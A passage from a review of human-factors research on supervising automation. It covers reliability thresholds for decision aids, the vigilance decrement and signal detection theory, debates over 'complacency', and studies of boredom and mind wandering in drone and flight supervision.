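An aid can also be so unreliable that people would do better without it. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which this happens, using 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. They scored each comparison positive if the aid had significantly improved performance, negative if it had significantly harmed it, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aids' reliability, and the line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from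 63% to 77%. Engineers and researchers have since used 70% as a rule of thumb for the reliability below which an aid stops helping.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They measured the size of each effect instead of only its direction and significance, and dropped several studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. Their estimate was 65%, close to the original, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

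The threshold rests on little evidence of harm. Only two of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analyzed showed people doing worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossover point to estimate. The exceptions to the threshold are also large. In one visual search task, an aid that was only 67% reliable helped people a great deal, while certified air traffic controllers gained almost nothing from a different aid with the same reliability. In a drone-flying simulation, an aid that was 80% reliable left people slightly worse off, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

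A single reliability percentage can also be misleading, because it is the share of all cases in which the aid is right, including those in which nothing is wrong and it stays silent. If a fault is present in one check out of 10,000, an alarm that never sounds is 99.99% reliable but detects no faults. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict software passed their 65% threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored as a correct response, but failed if they counted none of those pairs.

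So the figure is best treated as a rough warning about aids that are wrong a third of the time. It doesn't show how closely to watch an aid that is right 99% of the time, which is where the question of adequate checking usually arises. Overreliance is easier to identify below the threshold, because people's performance with the aid can be compared with their performance without it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

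### Is complacency only a label?

Some critics doubt that complacency is worth measuring. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that several popular ideas about people and automation were "folk models", everyday explanations with a scientific appearance. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

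Accident investigators use the word "complacency" broadly. *Complacency: A Useful Concept in Safety Investigations?*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of cases in which trains struck or nearly struck track workers. The review assigned "complacency and over familiarity" to 75% of the cases, more than any other factor. In one near miss, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team assumed they could walk back along an open line after lunch because they had done so without trouble earlier in the day. No automation was involved. Saying that the team judged the risk from a single uneventful walk is more useful to an investigator than calling them complacent.

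Calling an operator complacent can also be unfair. Moray and Inagaki wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when a badly designed system may be at fault. An investigator knows afterwards which display mattered and when, which the operator didn't know while dividing their attention.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related ideas against the critics. These were trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that all three can be measured through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, that they are distinct from performance, and that claims about them are falsifiable. They also accused the critics of misdescribing their work on designing automated systems.

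The reply is convincing about trust and workload, which researchers can measure before anything goes wrong. It is less convincing about complacency, because showing that someone trusts a machine does not show that they checked it too little. Moray and Inagaki's definition answers more of the criticism because it concerns how often a person looks, which an eye tracker can record. Under this definition, a person who looked as often as the standard required was not complacent, even if they missed the failure.

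Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still object to the common view of people as components of a work system, which they trace to Newton and the eighteenth-century philosopher La Mettrie. An optimal rate of looking does treat the operator somewhat like a component, described by an inspection interval and the effort each glance takes. It is fairest as a standard for the whole arrangement, including the employer who decides how much other work the operator has. If a job requires a look every five minutes but leaves time for one only every twenty, even a conscientious operator will fall short.

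## Vigilance decline over a long watch

An operator who looks at a display as often as the job requires may still miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have studied it since the 1940s, mostly with tasks that involve no automation.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

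Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948. Shalev describes the set-up in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a signal. Some people watched for two hours without a break, some for one hour, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

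*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell sharply after the first half hour of a two-hour watch, by about 10%, and then declined more gradually. People who rested after half an hour recovered fully.

Mackworth also tried two additions to the two-hour watch. In one, participants had to listen for a telephone message. They performed worse overall while waiting for it, but when a message after an hour urged them to try harder, their detection rose steeply. In the other, participants were told to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a "danger zone", which happened after an hour. This made no difference. Shalev concludes that people cannot keep up performance over long periods, but the telephone result suggests that people an hour into a watch can do better than they are doing.

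Later experiments confirmed the decline but showed that it can be modest. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, the decline was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He complained that experimenters seldom measured beforehand how easy the signal was to detect, and that they averaged results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest. In later work he estimated that at least half of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. If so, cutting a watch from two hours to one will prevent little of it.

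### Signal detection theory

Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or just more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false reports as well as correct ones. A signal that the person reports is a hit, and one that they fail to report is a miss. A non-signal that they report as a signal is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of signals, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of non-signals.

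The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how much a movement of the pointer looked like a skip. The amount varies at random, following one bell curve for signals and another for non-signals. Signals give more evidence on average, but the two curves overlap. The observer sets a cut-off and reports a signal whenever the evidence is above it.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the observer is reluctant to report.

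Both can be calculated from H and F. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Put the average for non-signals at 0, the average for signals at d′ and the cut-off at k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the non-signal curve above k, so z(F) = −k. In the same way, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

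d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and because the midpoint is at d′/2, the criterion is k − d′/2, or

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The table applies these formulas to an observer at the start of a watch and to three ways the same person might have changed an hour later.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| More reluctant to report | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
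| Less able to tell signals apart | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Not watching a fifth of the time | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | 0.41 |

The reluctant observer and the less sensitive one miss the same number of signals and differ only in their false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that an experimenter who records only detections cannot tell whether an observer has become reluctant or less sensitive. The less sensitive observer's criterion also rises, although their cut-off has not moved, because the average for signals has dropped and the midpoint between the curves now lies below the cut-off instead of level with it.

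The last row shows a limit of the theory. This person is as sensitive and as willing to report as at the start, but looks away a fifth of the time and reports nothing while doing so. In the formulas, these gaps appear as lower sensitivity and greater caution. Psychologists call such gaps lapses, and Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963.

### Reluctance, sensitivity and lapses

Researchers disagreed about the cause of the decline as soon as they began to apply the theory. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. The two pairs used different tasks, and the pace of events turned out to matter.

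In 1979 Parasuraman tested this with sounds. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a slightly louder tone in a series, so they had to remember what the normal tone sounded like. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the normal tone and the sounds came at 30 a minute rather than 15. Hits and false alarms both declined in all the conditions, as they do when people adopt a stricter criterion.

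In 1995, See and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most kinds of vigilance task, by an average of 0.71 on their standardised scale. But many such studies record too few false alarms to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a growing reluctance to report signals. Suppose an observer's sensitivity stays at 4 while they become more reluctant, so that hits fall from 84% to 69% and false alarms from 0.13% to 0.02%. Among 300 non-signals, the experimenter will probably count no false alarms either before or after, so the fall in hits will look like a loss of sensitivity.

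Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this criticism in 2016 and tested it with a task in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals. One group saw these targets only among names of ordinary objects, while the other also saw names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less able to tell the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature.

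A newer method varies the strength of the signal and accounts for lapses separately. The first study to use it found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that some apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it would be wrong to rule out real losses in every kind of watch.

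The evidence is therefore strongest for growing reluctance, and good for lapses. A real loss of sensitivity is most likely when events come fast and the observer has to compare them with something from memory. Most supervisors of automation watch displays that change slowly, so they are more likely to stop reporting doubtful signs, or to stop looking, than to lose the ability to see them.

### Why rare signals are missed

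Reluctance to report can be a reasonable response to rare signals. Suppose 10 events in 1,000 are signals. At the start of the watch, the observer in the table misses one signal and raises 99 false alarms, making 100 errors. The reluctant observer misses three signals but raises about 20 false alarms, making about 23 errors.

The criterion that minimises the total cost of errors depends on the proportion of events that are signals, p, and on the relative cost of the two kinds of error:

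best c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If signals are one event in 100, d′ is 2.56 and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.8, and an observer who uses it will catch only three signals in ten. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is zero and the observer should catch nine in ten. An observer who hears complaints about every false alarm, and never learns of the misses, may drift towards the higher criterion even in a job where misses are far worse.

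People adjust their criterion to the frequency of signals. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants rows of six disks and asked them to report any row in which one disk was larger than the others. These targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. Hits and false alarms were both more common when targets were more common. Sensitivity did not change over time, but the criterion became stricter, especially when targets were rare.

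This suggests that part of the decline may occur because people start a watch expecting too many signals and become stricter about what they report as they learn how rare signals are. Craig found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. Participants are likely to expect too many signals because, as Teichner noted, experimenters usually give them a short practice session with signals at a much higher rate than in the watch itself. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals detected more in later sessions, whether signals were then frequent or rare.

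If learning the true rate fully explained the decline, the decline would be partly a product of the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further, arguing that it arises because experimenters impose an artificial watch on people who did not choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars also detect fewer critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and that surveillance and military monitoring show similar declines. But they also cite a study in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms did not fall over time. The failures of wartime radar operators also count against Hancock's argument, because they prompted the laboratory work.

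### Why detection falls with time

Learning how rare signals are explains why people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one, but not why they lapse or why a short rest helps. The most widely held theory is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the resource can recover. Two findings support this theory: detection often falls more steeply when the task is harder, and sleep loss makes the decline worse.

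In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tested this resource-depletion theory by interrupting people during a watch. In their second experiment, 521 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from the centre of a screen. Partway through, each student spent just under two minutes resting, carrying on, or doing one of three other tasks. The theory predicted that rest would help most and carrying on would help least. It also predicted that, of the other tasks, remembering letters would do the least harm, because it had the least in common with watching for ovals. The groups came out in the predicted order, which would have happened by luck 1.7% of the time.

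The result is weaker than it sounds. Only the resting group's gain in sensitivity and the continuing group's loss were clearly larger than chance, so the order of the three groups in between is uncertain. In addition, simulations described by Klein and Feltmate show that Helton and Russell's measure of sensitivity can fall when only the criterion has changed.

A deeper problem is that nobody has identified the resource. Inferring its depletion from a fall in detection, and then explaining the fall by the depletion, is circular. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model". Mackworth's telephone message is also hard to explain, since it improved detection without giving anyone a rest. In a later experiment by Reteig and colleagues, an unexpected offer of money after an hour partly reversed the decline. Supporters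 could answer that people hold something in reserve. One proposal is that the reserve is glycogen, a form of stored sugar in the brain, and that people draw on it when a task seems worthwhile. Hemmerich and colleagues say this needs more evidence.

Underload theories assume the opposite, that a watch demands too little, so people grow bored, respond mindlessly or turn to their own thoughts. In some experiments people have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and making a task more varied or engaging has helped. But underload does not explain why harder tasks often produce steeper declines. It also does not easily explain why Helton and Russell's students recovered best when they only watched a countdown, which is hardly more stimulating than a memory test. Each theory could be right about different tasks. In one experiment detection declined under low and high mental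 load but not under moderate load, though later studies have not always repeated the result.

In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed another reason why easy work might be harmful. Their theory of malleable attentional resources is that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, so a driver whose car does most of the driving has less attention available if something goes wrong. In their driving simulator, people did a side task whenever they had time to spare. The more of the driving the automation did, the fewer correct answers they gave per second spent looking at the side task. This fits a reduced capacity, but people may also have worked more slowly because nothing hurried them. The theory concerns how much a task demands rather than how long it lasts, so it does not by itself explain why detection falls during a watch whose demands never change.

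Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the depletion and underload explanations in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. In their theory, total attention stays constant, and the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on a task takes executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and resist distraction. This control weakens over time, so more attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

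*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on data from 617 people who had done a 33-minute computer task. On most trials, they pressed a key to show which way the middle arrow in a row of five pointed. The experimenters measured executive control by how much slower and less accurate people were when the other arrows pointed the opposite way. Occasionally the middle arrow was out of line, and people had to press a different key.

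Executive control and detection of the misplaced arrow both declined, and detection fell more steeply among people whose control weakened most. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other, and detection also declined among people whose control did not weaken. The correlation may be weak partly because the measure of change in each person's control was unreliable. The data also contained no record of mind wandering, so they could not show where people's attention went. Weakening control may contribute to the decline in detection, but these results give little support to a theory that it is the main cause.

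Other researchers think people remain able to keep watching but become less willing to. The opportunity-cost theory, which Kurzban and colleagues set out in 2013, holds that people weigh the benefit of continuing a task against what else they could do with their attention, often without being aware of it. This explains why money helps and why, as Esterman and colleagues found, performance declines less when a mistake could lose people a large sum. It can also explain the effect of the telephone message, which may have made the task seem more worthwhile.

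However, incentives usually help only partly or briefly, and the radar operators missed submarines even when lives depended on finding them. The theory is also hard to disprove unless someone independently measures the value of the alternatives. Otherwise, a supporter can explain any lapse by saying that something else must have seemed more rewarding.

Strategic allocation theory extends the same idea, holding that people divide a limited capacity among tasks to get the greatest expected reward. They weigh external incentives, interest in the work, the effort it takes and the value of planning. On this view, the decline reflects a change in how worthwhile watching seems and may not be a failure. The theory can accommodate more of the evidence than its rivals, including what people say about their own experience, but it is even harder to test because it includes so many kinds of value.

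It is also unclear whether theories based on value apply to animals. Rats and jumping spiders respond less as a watch goes on, and caffeine counteracts the decline in both. Spiders presumably do not estimate the value of planning, although a simpler mechanism might have a similar effect. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. Still, the quick recoveries after a message or an offer of money show that at least part of the decline is not due to an inability to detect the signal.

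### How vigilance decline differs from complacency

Time on a monotonous task is enough to reduce vigilance, as it did for Mackworth's participants, who had no automation to rely on. Complacency arises only when a machine does part of the monitoring, and usually when the person also has other work competing for their attention.

In the 1993 experiments, people became complacent only when they had other tasks to do, so monotony is unlikely to explain their complacency. In Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic study, by contrast, students missed conflicts only in the last half hour, and about equally often with and without a computer aid. This looks like a decline in vigilance that the aid did not worsen.

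Vigilance decline and complacency can both appear within about 20 minutes, so timing is a poor way to tell them apart. A better test is to compare people with and without the automation at the same point in the watch, when signals are equally rare for both groups. If both groups get worse over the watch, the cause is probably time on the task. If the group with automation misses more signals, complacency is a possible reason, but the experimenter still needs a standard for how much checking was enough.

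In practice the two can combine, because automation makes the signals that reach a person much rarer. Suppose one event in 100 needs action and a machine handles 99% of those correctly. Its supervisor then has to catch one event in 10,000. If sensitivity is 2.56 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion doubles from 1.8 to 3.6, and a supervisor who adopted it would catch only about 1% of the machine's failures. Few employers would accept that rate, but a supervisor who has seen thousands of correct outputs in a row may drift towards that criterion.

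In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, fewer people noticed a single automation failure when it came late. By then they had been watching for longer, and they had also seen the automation work without fault for longer. Both may have contributed, but we cannot tell from the result how much each did.

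## Boredom and mind wandering

Participants in vigilance experiments often report boredom, and some underload theories attribute their declining detection to it. Boredom is easy to confuse with tiredness and mind wandering, but each can occur without the others.

### Boredom, fatigue and wandering thoughts

Boredom is wanting to be engaged in something and failing to be. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, add that bored people blame their surroundings for it. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, describes boredom as having a cognitive part, the judgement that a task is unimportant or too easy, and an emotional part, which includes frustration and dissatisfaction.

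Researchers disagree about whether a bored person is sluggish or restless. Much vigilance research associates boredom with low arousal. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) instead describes it as a state of heightened arousal, in which people are frustrated because they need something to do. A sluggish supervisor will probably do less of everything, whereas a restless one will look for something to do, either within the job or outside it.

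Boredom proneness is a lasting tendency to become bored. The usual measure is the Boredom Proneness Scale, which has 28 yes-or-no items. Gawron quotes one: "It is easy for me to concentrate on my activities." In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues put the American average at about 10.5 and describe scores above 15 as very high. A dull enough job will bore almost anyone, including people with low scores.

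Fatigue comes mainly from a lack of sleep, according to Hart, and it reduces alertness whether or not the person is busy. A tired person wants to stop, while a bored person wants something better to do. Fatigue and boredom often occur together. In a study of fatigue among Predator drone operators, 92% of the pilots reported moderate to total boredom, and even a four-hour shift left people tired and bored.

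Mind wandering is a shift of attention from the task to one's own thoughts. Some people do it deliberately to escape a dull task, and others don't notice that they are doing it. Estimates in the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review range from 24% to 60% of people's time. Mind wandering differs from boredom, which is a feeling, so someone can be bored and still watch closely, or enjoy a daydream without being bored. Looking at a phone is not mind wandering, because something outside the person has taken their attention.

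Bored people tend to perform worse. In *Physiological, subjective, and performance correlates of reported boredom and monotony* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1975), 45 men spent an hour at a simulated radar screen, responding as fast as they could to infrequent changes in letters and numbers. Those who reported more boredom reacted more slowly, according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues. Hart cites another experiment, in which people less prone to boredom were better at detecting flickers and said they were less bored. Neither result shows that boredom caused the poor performance. People may find a task more boring because they are doing badly at it, or a bad night's sleep may cause both.

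### Four hours with slow drones

Mary Cummings and her colleagues at MIT studied boredom in a longer and more realistic setting. Hart's thesis describes the experiment in detail, and *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, but software failures spoiled the data from nine of them.

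Each participant spent four hours supervising four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. An automated planner scheduled the vehicles, and the participant identified targets, approved missile launches, answered messages from a command centre and reviewed new plans. The system prompted participants to review a plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

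The researchers deliberately made the mission dull. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and there were only four targets to find, with one becoming available each hour. Participants had internet access on a second screen, snacks, magazines, their own phones and books, and each other's company. The best performer could win a $250 gift card.

The researchers used video recordings to classify what each person was doing at every moment. On average, people gave the mission their undivided attention 34% of the time and watched it while doing something else, such as eating or talking, 22% of the time. They were distracted, meaning they paid no attention to it, for the remaining 44%, mostly by phones, email, homework or reading. The share of time individuals spent distracted ranged from 7% to 79%. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

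These figures probably underestimate how often people stopped paying attention to the mission. On camera, someone studying the map looks the same as someone staring at it while thinking about something else, so some mind wandering must have counted as undivided attention.

People also made work for themselves. The mission required them to be busy for 1.9% of the time, but they were busy for 11.4%, mostly because they revised plans, set up searches and edited targets without any prompt. Those who had to review a plan every 30 minutes did about as much work in total as those who had to review one every 10 minutes. Hart concludes that people crave at least a moderate workload. The gift card may also explain some of the extra effort, since people who did more found and destroyed targets faster.

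The extra work hurt performance. Busier people's vehicles kept track of targets less well, which Hart attributes to people interrupting an automated planner that tracked targets better when left alone. Busier people also answered the command centre's questions less accurately. If boredom caused the extra work, it led people to interfere with the automation, which is nearly the opposite of relying on it too much.

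People who gave the mission more undivided attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets. The rank correlation was 0.37, so attention accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's ranking. Chance could just about explain a correlation of this size.

### Switching attention

Mastracchio and colleagues found that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The average participant was distracted for 44% of it, so a top performer could exceed a third and still be more attentive than average.

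The second-best performer scored only 1% below the winner by switching regularly between the mission and other things, paying just enough attention to help the automation when necessary. Mastracchio and colleagues say he was distracted for almost a third of the time, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues put it at 45%. The higher figure is more plausible. If four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time, the runner-up must have been one of them, because the winner was distracted for only 10%.

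Switching can work because the delay in responding depends more on the length of each absence than on the total time away. Suppose two people each ignore the screen for 80 minutes in four hours, one for two minutes at a time and the other in a single break. Each has a one-in-three chance of being away when something happens. If they are away, the first notices it after one minute on average and the second after 40 minutes. Averaged over all events, the delay is 20 seconds for the first person and about 13 minutes for the second.

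This assumes that an event stays visible until someone looks, as many did in the simulation. A window opened when a vehicle found a target, messages arrived with a tone and blinked until the person acknowledged them, and the button for a new plan also blinked. On the Royal Majesty, however, an officer who looked back at the instruments every two minutes would have missed the fault unless he read the receiver's screen in the chart room.

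Recommending a strategy because one successful person used it is risky. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to induce one such strategy in others with chimes that sounded more and less often in a repeating cycle. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. The chimes did not improve performance, and some students were confused to hear them when they were already working.

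Only the most distracted student's attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average with them and below it without them, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues take as a sign that chimes may help distractible people. But his score was lower with the chimes than without them, possibly because the session with chimes was his first and he improved with practice.

On average, the nine students were distracted for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment. The job was much the same, so distraction evidently depends on more than how dull the work is. The students averaged 7.8 on the Boredom Proneness Scale, well below the American average, which may partly explain why they were less distracted. Within the group, boredom proneness did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same boredom proneness score. With nine people, however,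 a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance.

### Northwest Airlines flight 188

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 flew more than 100 miles past its destination, Minneapolis. Hart cites the incident as an example of what automation does to vigilance, as do Mkrtchyan and colleagues. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when a controller told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer read back the correct frequency, but the crew never made contact on it. They were out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes. Nobody was hurt.

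The aviation news service AIN (2009) reported that the pilots told investigators they had not fallen asleep. They said they had been deep in discussion and had not monitored the aircraft or the controllers' calls, although both heard conversation on the radio. Neither noticed the messages from the airline's dispatchers. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the NTSB found that they were discussing how pilots request their flight schedules, and that each was using a personal laptop, against company policy. The board concluded that a conversation unrelated to operating the aircraft had distracted them (FlightSource, *NTSB Says Northwest Pilots’ Distraction Led to Overflight of Minneapolis*, 2010).

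Mkrtchyan and colleagues go further and say that automation contributed to the crew's low vigilance. Automation made the lapse possible, because two pilots cannot both use laptops while flying by hand. They may have taken the laptops out because they were bored. But once the conversation began they were absorbed in it, so they were neither bored nor lost in private thoughts.

It is also unclear whether the pilots relied too much on the autopilot, which kept the aircraft flying as it should. They neglected their own part of the work, which included answering the radio and noticing when to descend. AVweb's *NTSB Finds Communications Breakdown In Northwest Overflight* shows that the NTSB used the word "complacent" about air traffic controllers and their managers, not the pilots. Short radio silences are fairly common, and the board thought the controllers and managers might have become too used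 to them.

### Does a reliable machine make the mind wander?

In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues suggested that overreliance might lead to mind wandering because people who trust a reliable machine give it less attention, and the attention they save goes to unrelated thoughts. They left open whether mind wandering might also make people more prone to complacency.

Casner and Schooler asked pilots in a flight simulator what they were thinking about as they prepared to land. When the pilots had nothing to do, their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, and they thought about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. However, the experiment varied how much the automation did, not how reliable it was, so the pilots' minds may have wandered simply because they had less to do.

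*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested how an automated system's reliability affects mind wandering. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles, in a 50-minute session on each of two days. They clicked a button to acknowledge each manoeuvre, and if the drone was about to hit something, they clicked another to make it descend. The autopilot made an error in 5 of 67 trials (7%) on one day and 27 (40%) on the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about what they had been attending to. They also rated their trust in the system and their mental effort.

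Unrelated thoughts rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Thoughts about the task but not the immediate decision, such as how well the person was doing, showed no such rise. Reliability clearly affected trust, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 with the more reliable autopilot and 2.9 with the less reliable one. But reliability had no detectable effect on unrelated thoughts, and people who trusted the system more did not report more of them.

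With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a fairly large effect of reliability, even though having each person work with both autopilots made the comparison more sensitive. If the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 15 points, which is nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the whole session. Gouraud and colleagues calculated that they were very unlikely to have missed a link between trust and attention, but they based this calculation on the results themselves, a method they acknowledge others have criticised.

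The participants were also new to the task, and complacency may take longer than 50 minutes to develop. Even the better autopilot made far more errors than a real one would, although it made none for about the first 18 minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that minds wander more over a session, but only weak evidence that the autopilot's reliability has no effect on mind wandering.

Although their minds wandered, people caught 92% of the better autopilot's errors and 87% of the worse one's. (The paper prints these results under the wrong conditions, since people cannot have caught 23 errors by an autopilot that made only five.) In the second experiment of 1993, people who only had to watch the gauges also caught nearly every failure. Errors in the drone task were easy to see because an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close. People also had to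 click at every manoeuvre, which may have kept drawing their attention back.

When people's minds had wandered, they rated the task as less demanding, had smaller pupils and blinked more. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as perceptual decoupling, in which a person absorbed in thought takes in less of what is in front of them. They suggest that such a person may misjudge how demanding the work is. This misjudgment might lead them to take over a job they are not ready for, or to leave it to the machine despite its earlier errors.

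### Boredom-prone people and complacency

In a 2001 experiment with 40 students, Prinzel and colleagues also tested whether people who bore easily are more likely to become complacent. Students who scored high on the Complacency Potential Rating Scale averaged 25.87 on the Boredom Proneness Scale, compared with 14.85 for low scorers. Gawron reports a correlation of 0.60 between the two scales. Prinzel adds that boredom was related to how well people did the task.

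Prinzel uses this result to argue against the 1993 experimenters, who had treated boredom and complacency as separate. He thinks boredom makes people look for new stimulation, which can lead to complacency.

The complacency scale measures attitudes to automation, not how closely people monitor it. Students with high scores monitored worse than the others when the automated system's reliability was constant, but about as well when it varied. A tendency to boredom was therefore not enough to make them miss failures.

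The boredom scores are oddly high. On a scale of 28 yes-or-no items, an average of 25.87 would mean these students gave the bored answer to nearly every item. Even the lower group's average was close to the level that Mkrtchyan and colleagues call very high. Either the students were extremely unusual or the researchers scored the scale differently.

Absent-mindedness may also explain much of the link between boredom proneness and complacency potential, by raising people's scores on both scales. The students answered a third questionnaire, on everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts, and its correlation with each of the other two scales was about 0.7. Holding absent-mindedness constant reduces the correlation between the other two from 0.60 to about 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 40.

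*An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001) agrees with Prinzel that personality influences who becomes complacent. DeVries was one of Prinzel's co-authors and used the same three traits, so this is probably another account of the same experiment rather than a replication.

### Boredom after using generative AI

People can also become bored after working with a machine. In 2025 Wu and colleagues published four experiments in *Scientific Reports*, with about 3,500 participants in all. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review (Fortune, 2025). Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it. When they moved to the second task, they reported 11% less intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) and 20% more boredom.

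These participants became bored when they had to work without AI, perhaps because ordinary writing seemed tedious by comparison, whereas the drone supervisors were bored by watching a machine. Boredom on the second task therefore doesn't show that participants checked the AI too little, since that task involved no AI. It might still matter later if people who find unaided work dull do less of it and lose practice. The experiments measured how people felt from one short task to the next, which is too brief a period to show whether this happens.

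People who play too passive a role while working with AI may also find the work less satisfying. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a related study, not a replication, reports that passive participation in the early stages of creative work can reduce both satisfaction and the quality of the work. Writers who did well to begin with may suffer more when the AI takes over the creative part.

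## Why effort falls beside a reliable machine

Even busy people check a reliable machine less, so boredom cannot fully explain the lapse. Psychologists have suggested that people come to trust the machine, learn from experience that skipping a check does no harm, or ease off because they are sharing the work. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who trusts a machine too much needs better information about its errors, but that information will do little for someone who knows the machine can fail and has stopped looking anyway.

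### Trust

In the account based on trust, a supervisor who sees a machine succeed trusts it more and checks it less. The supervisor then notices fewer of its errors and so keeps trusting it.

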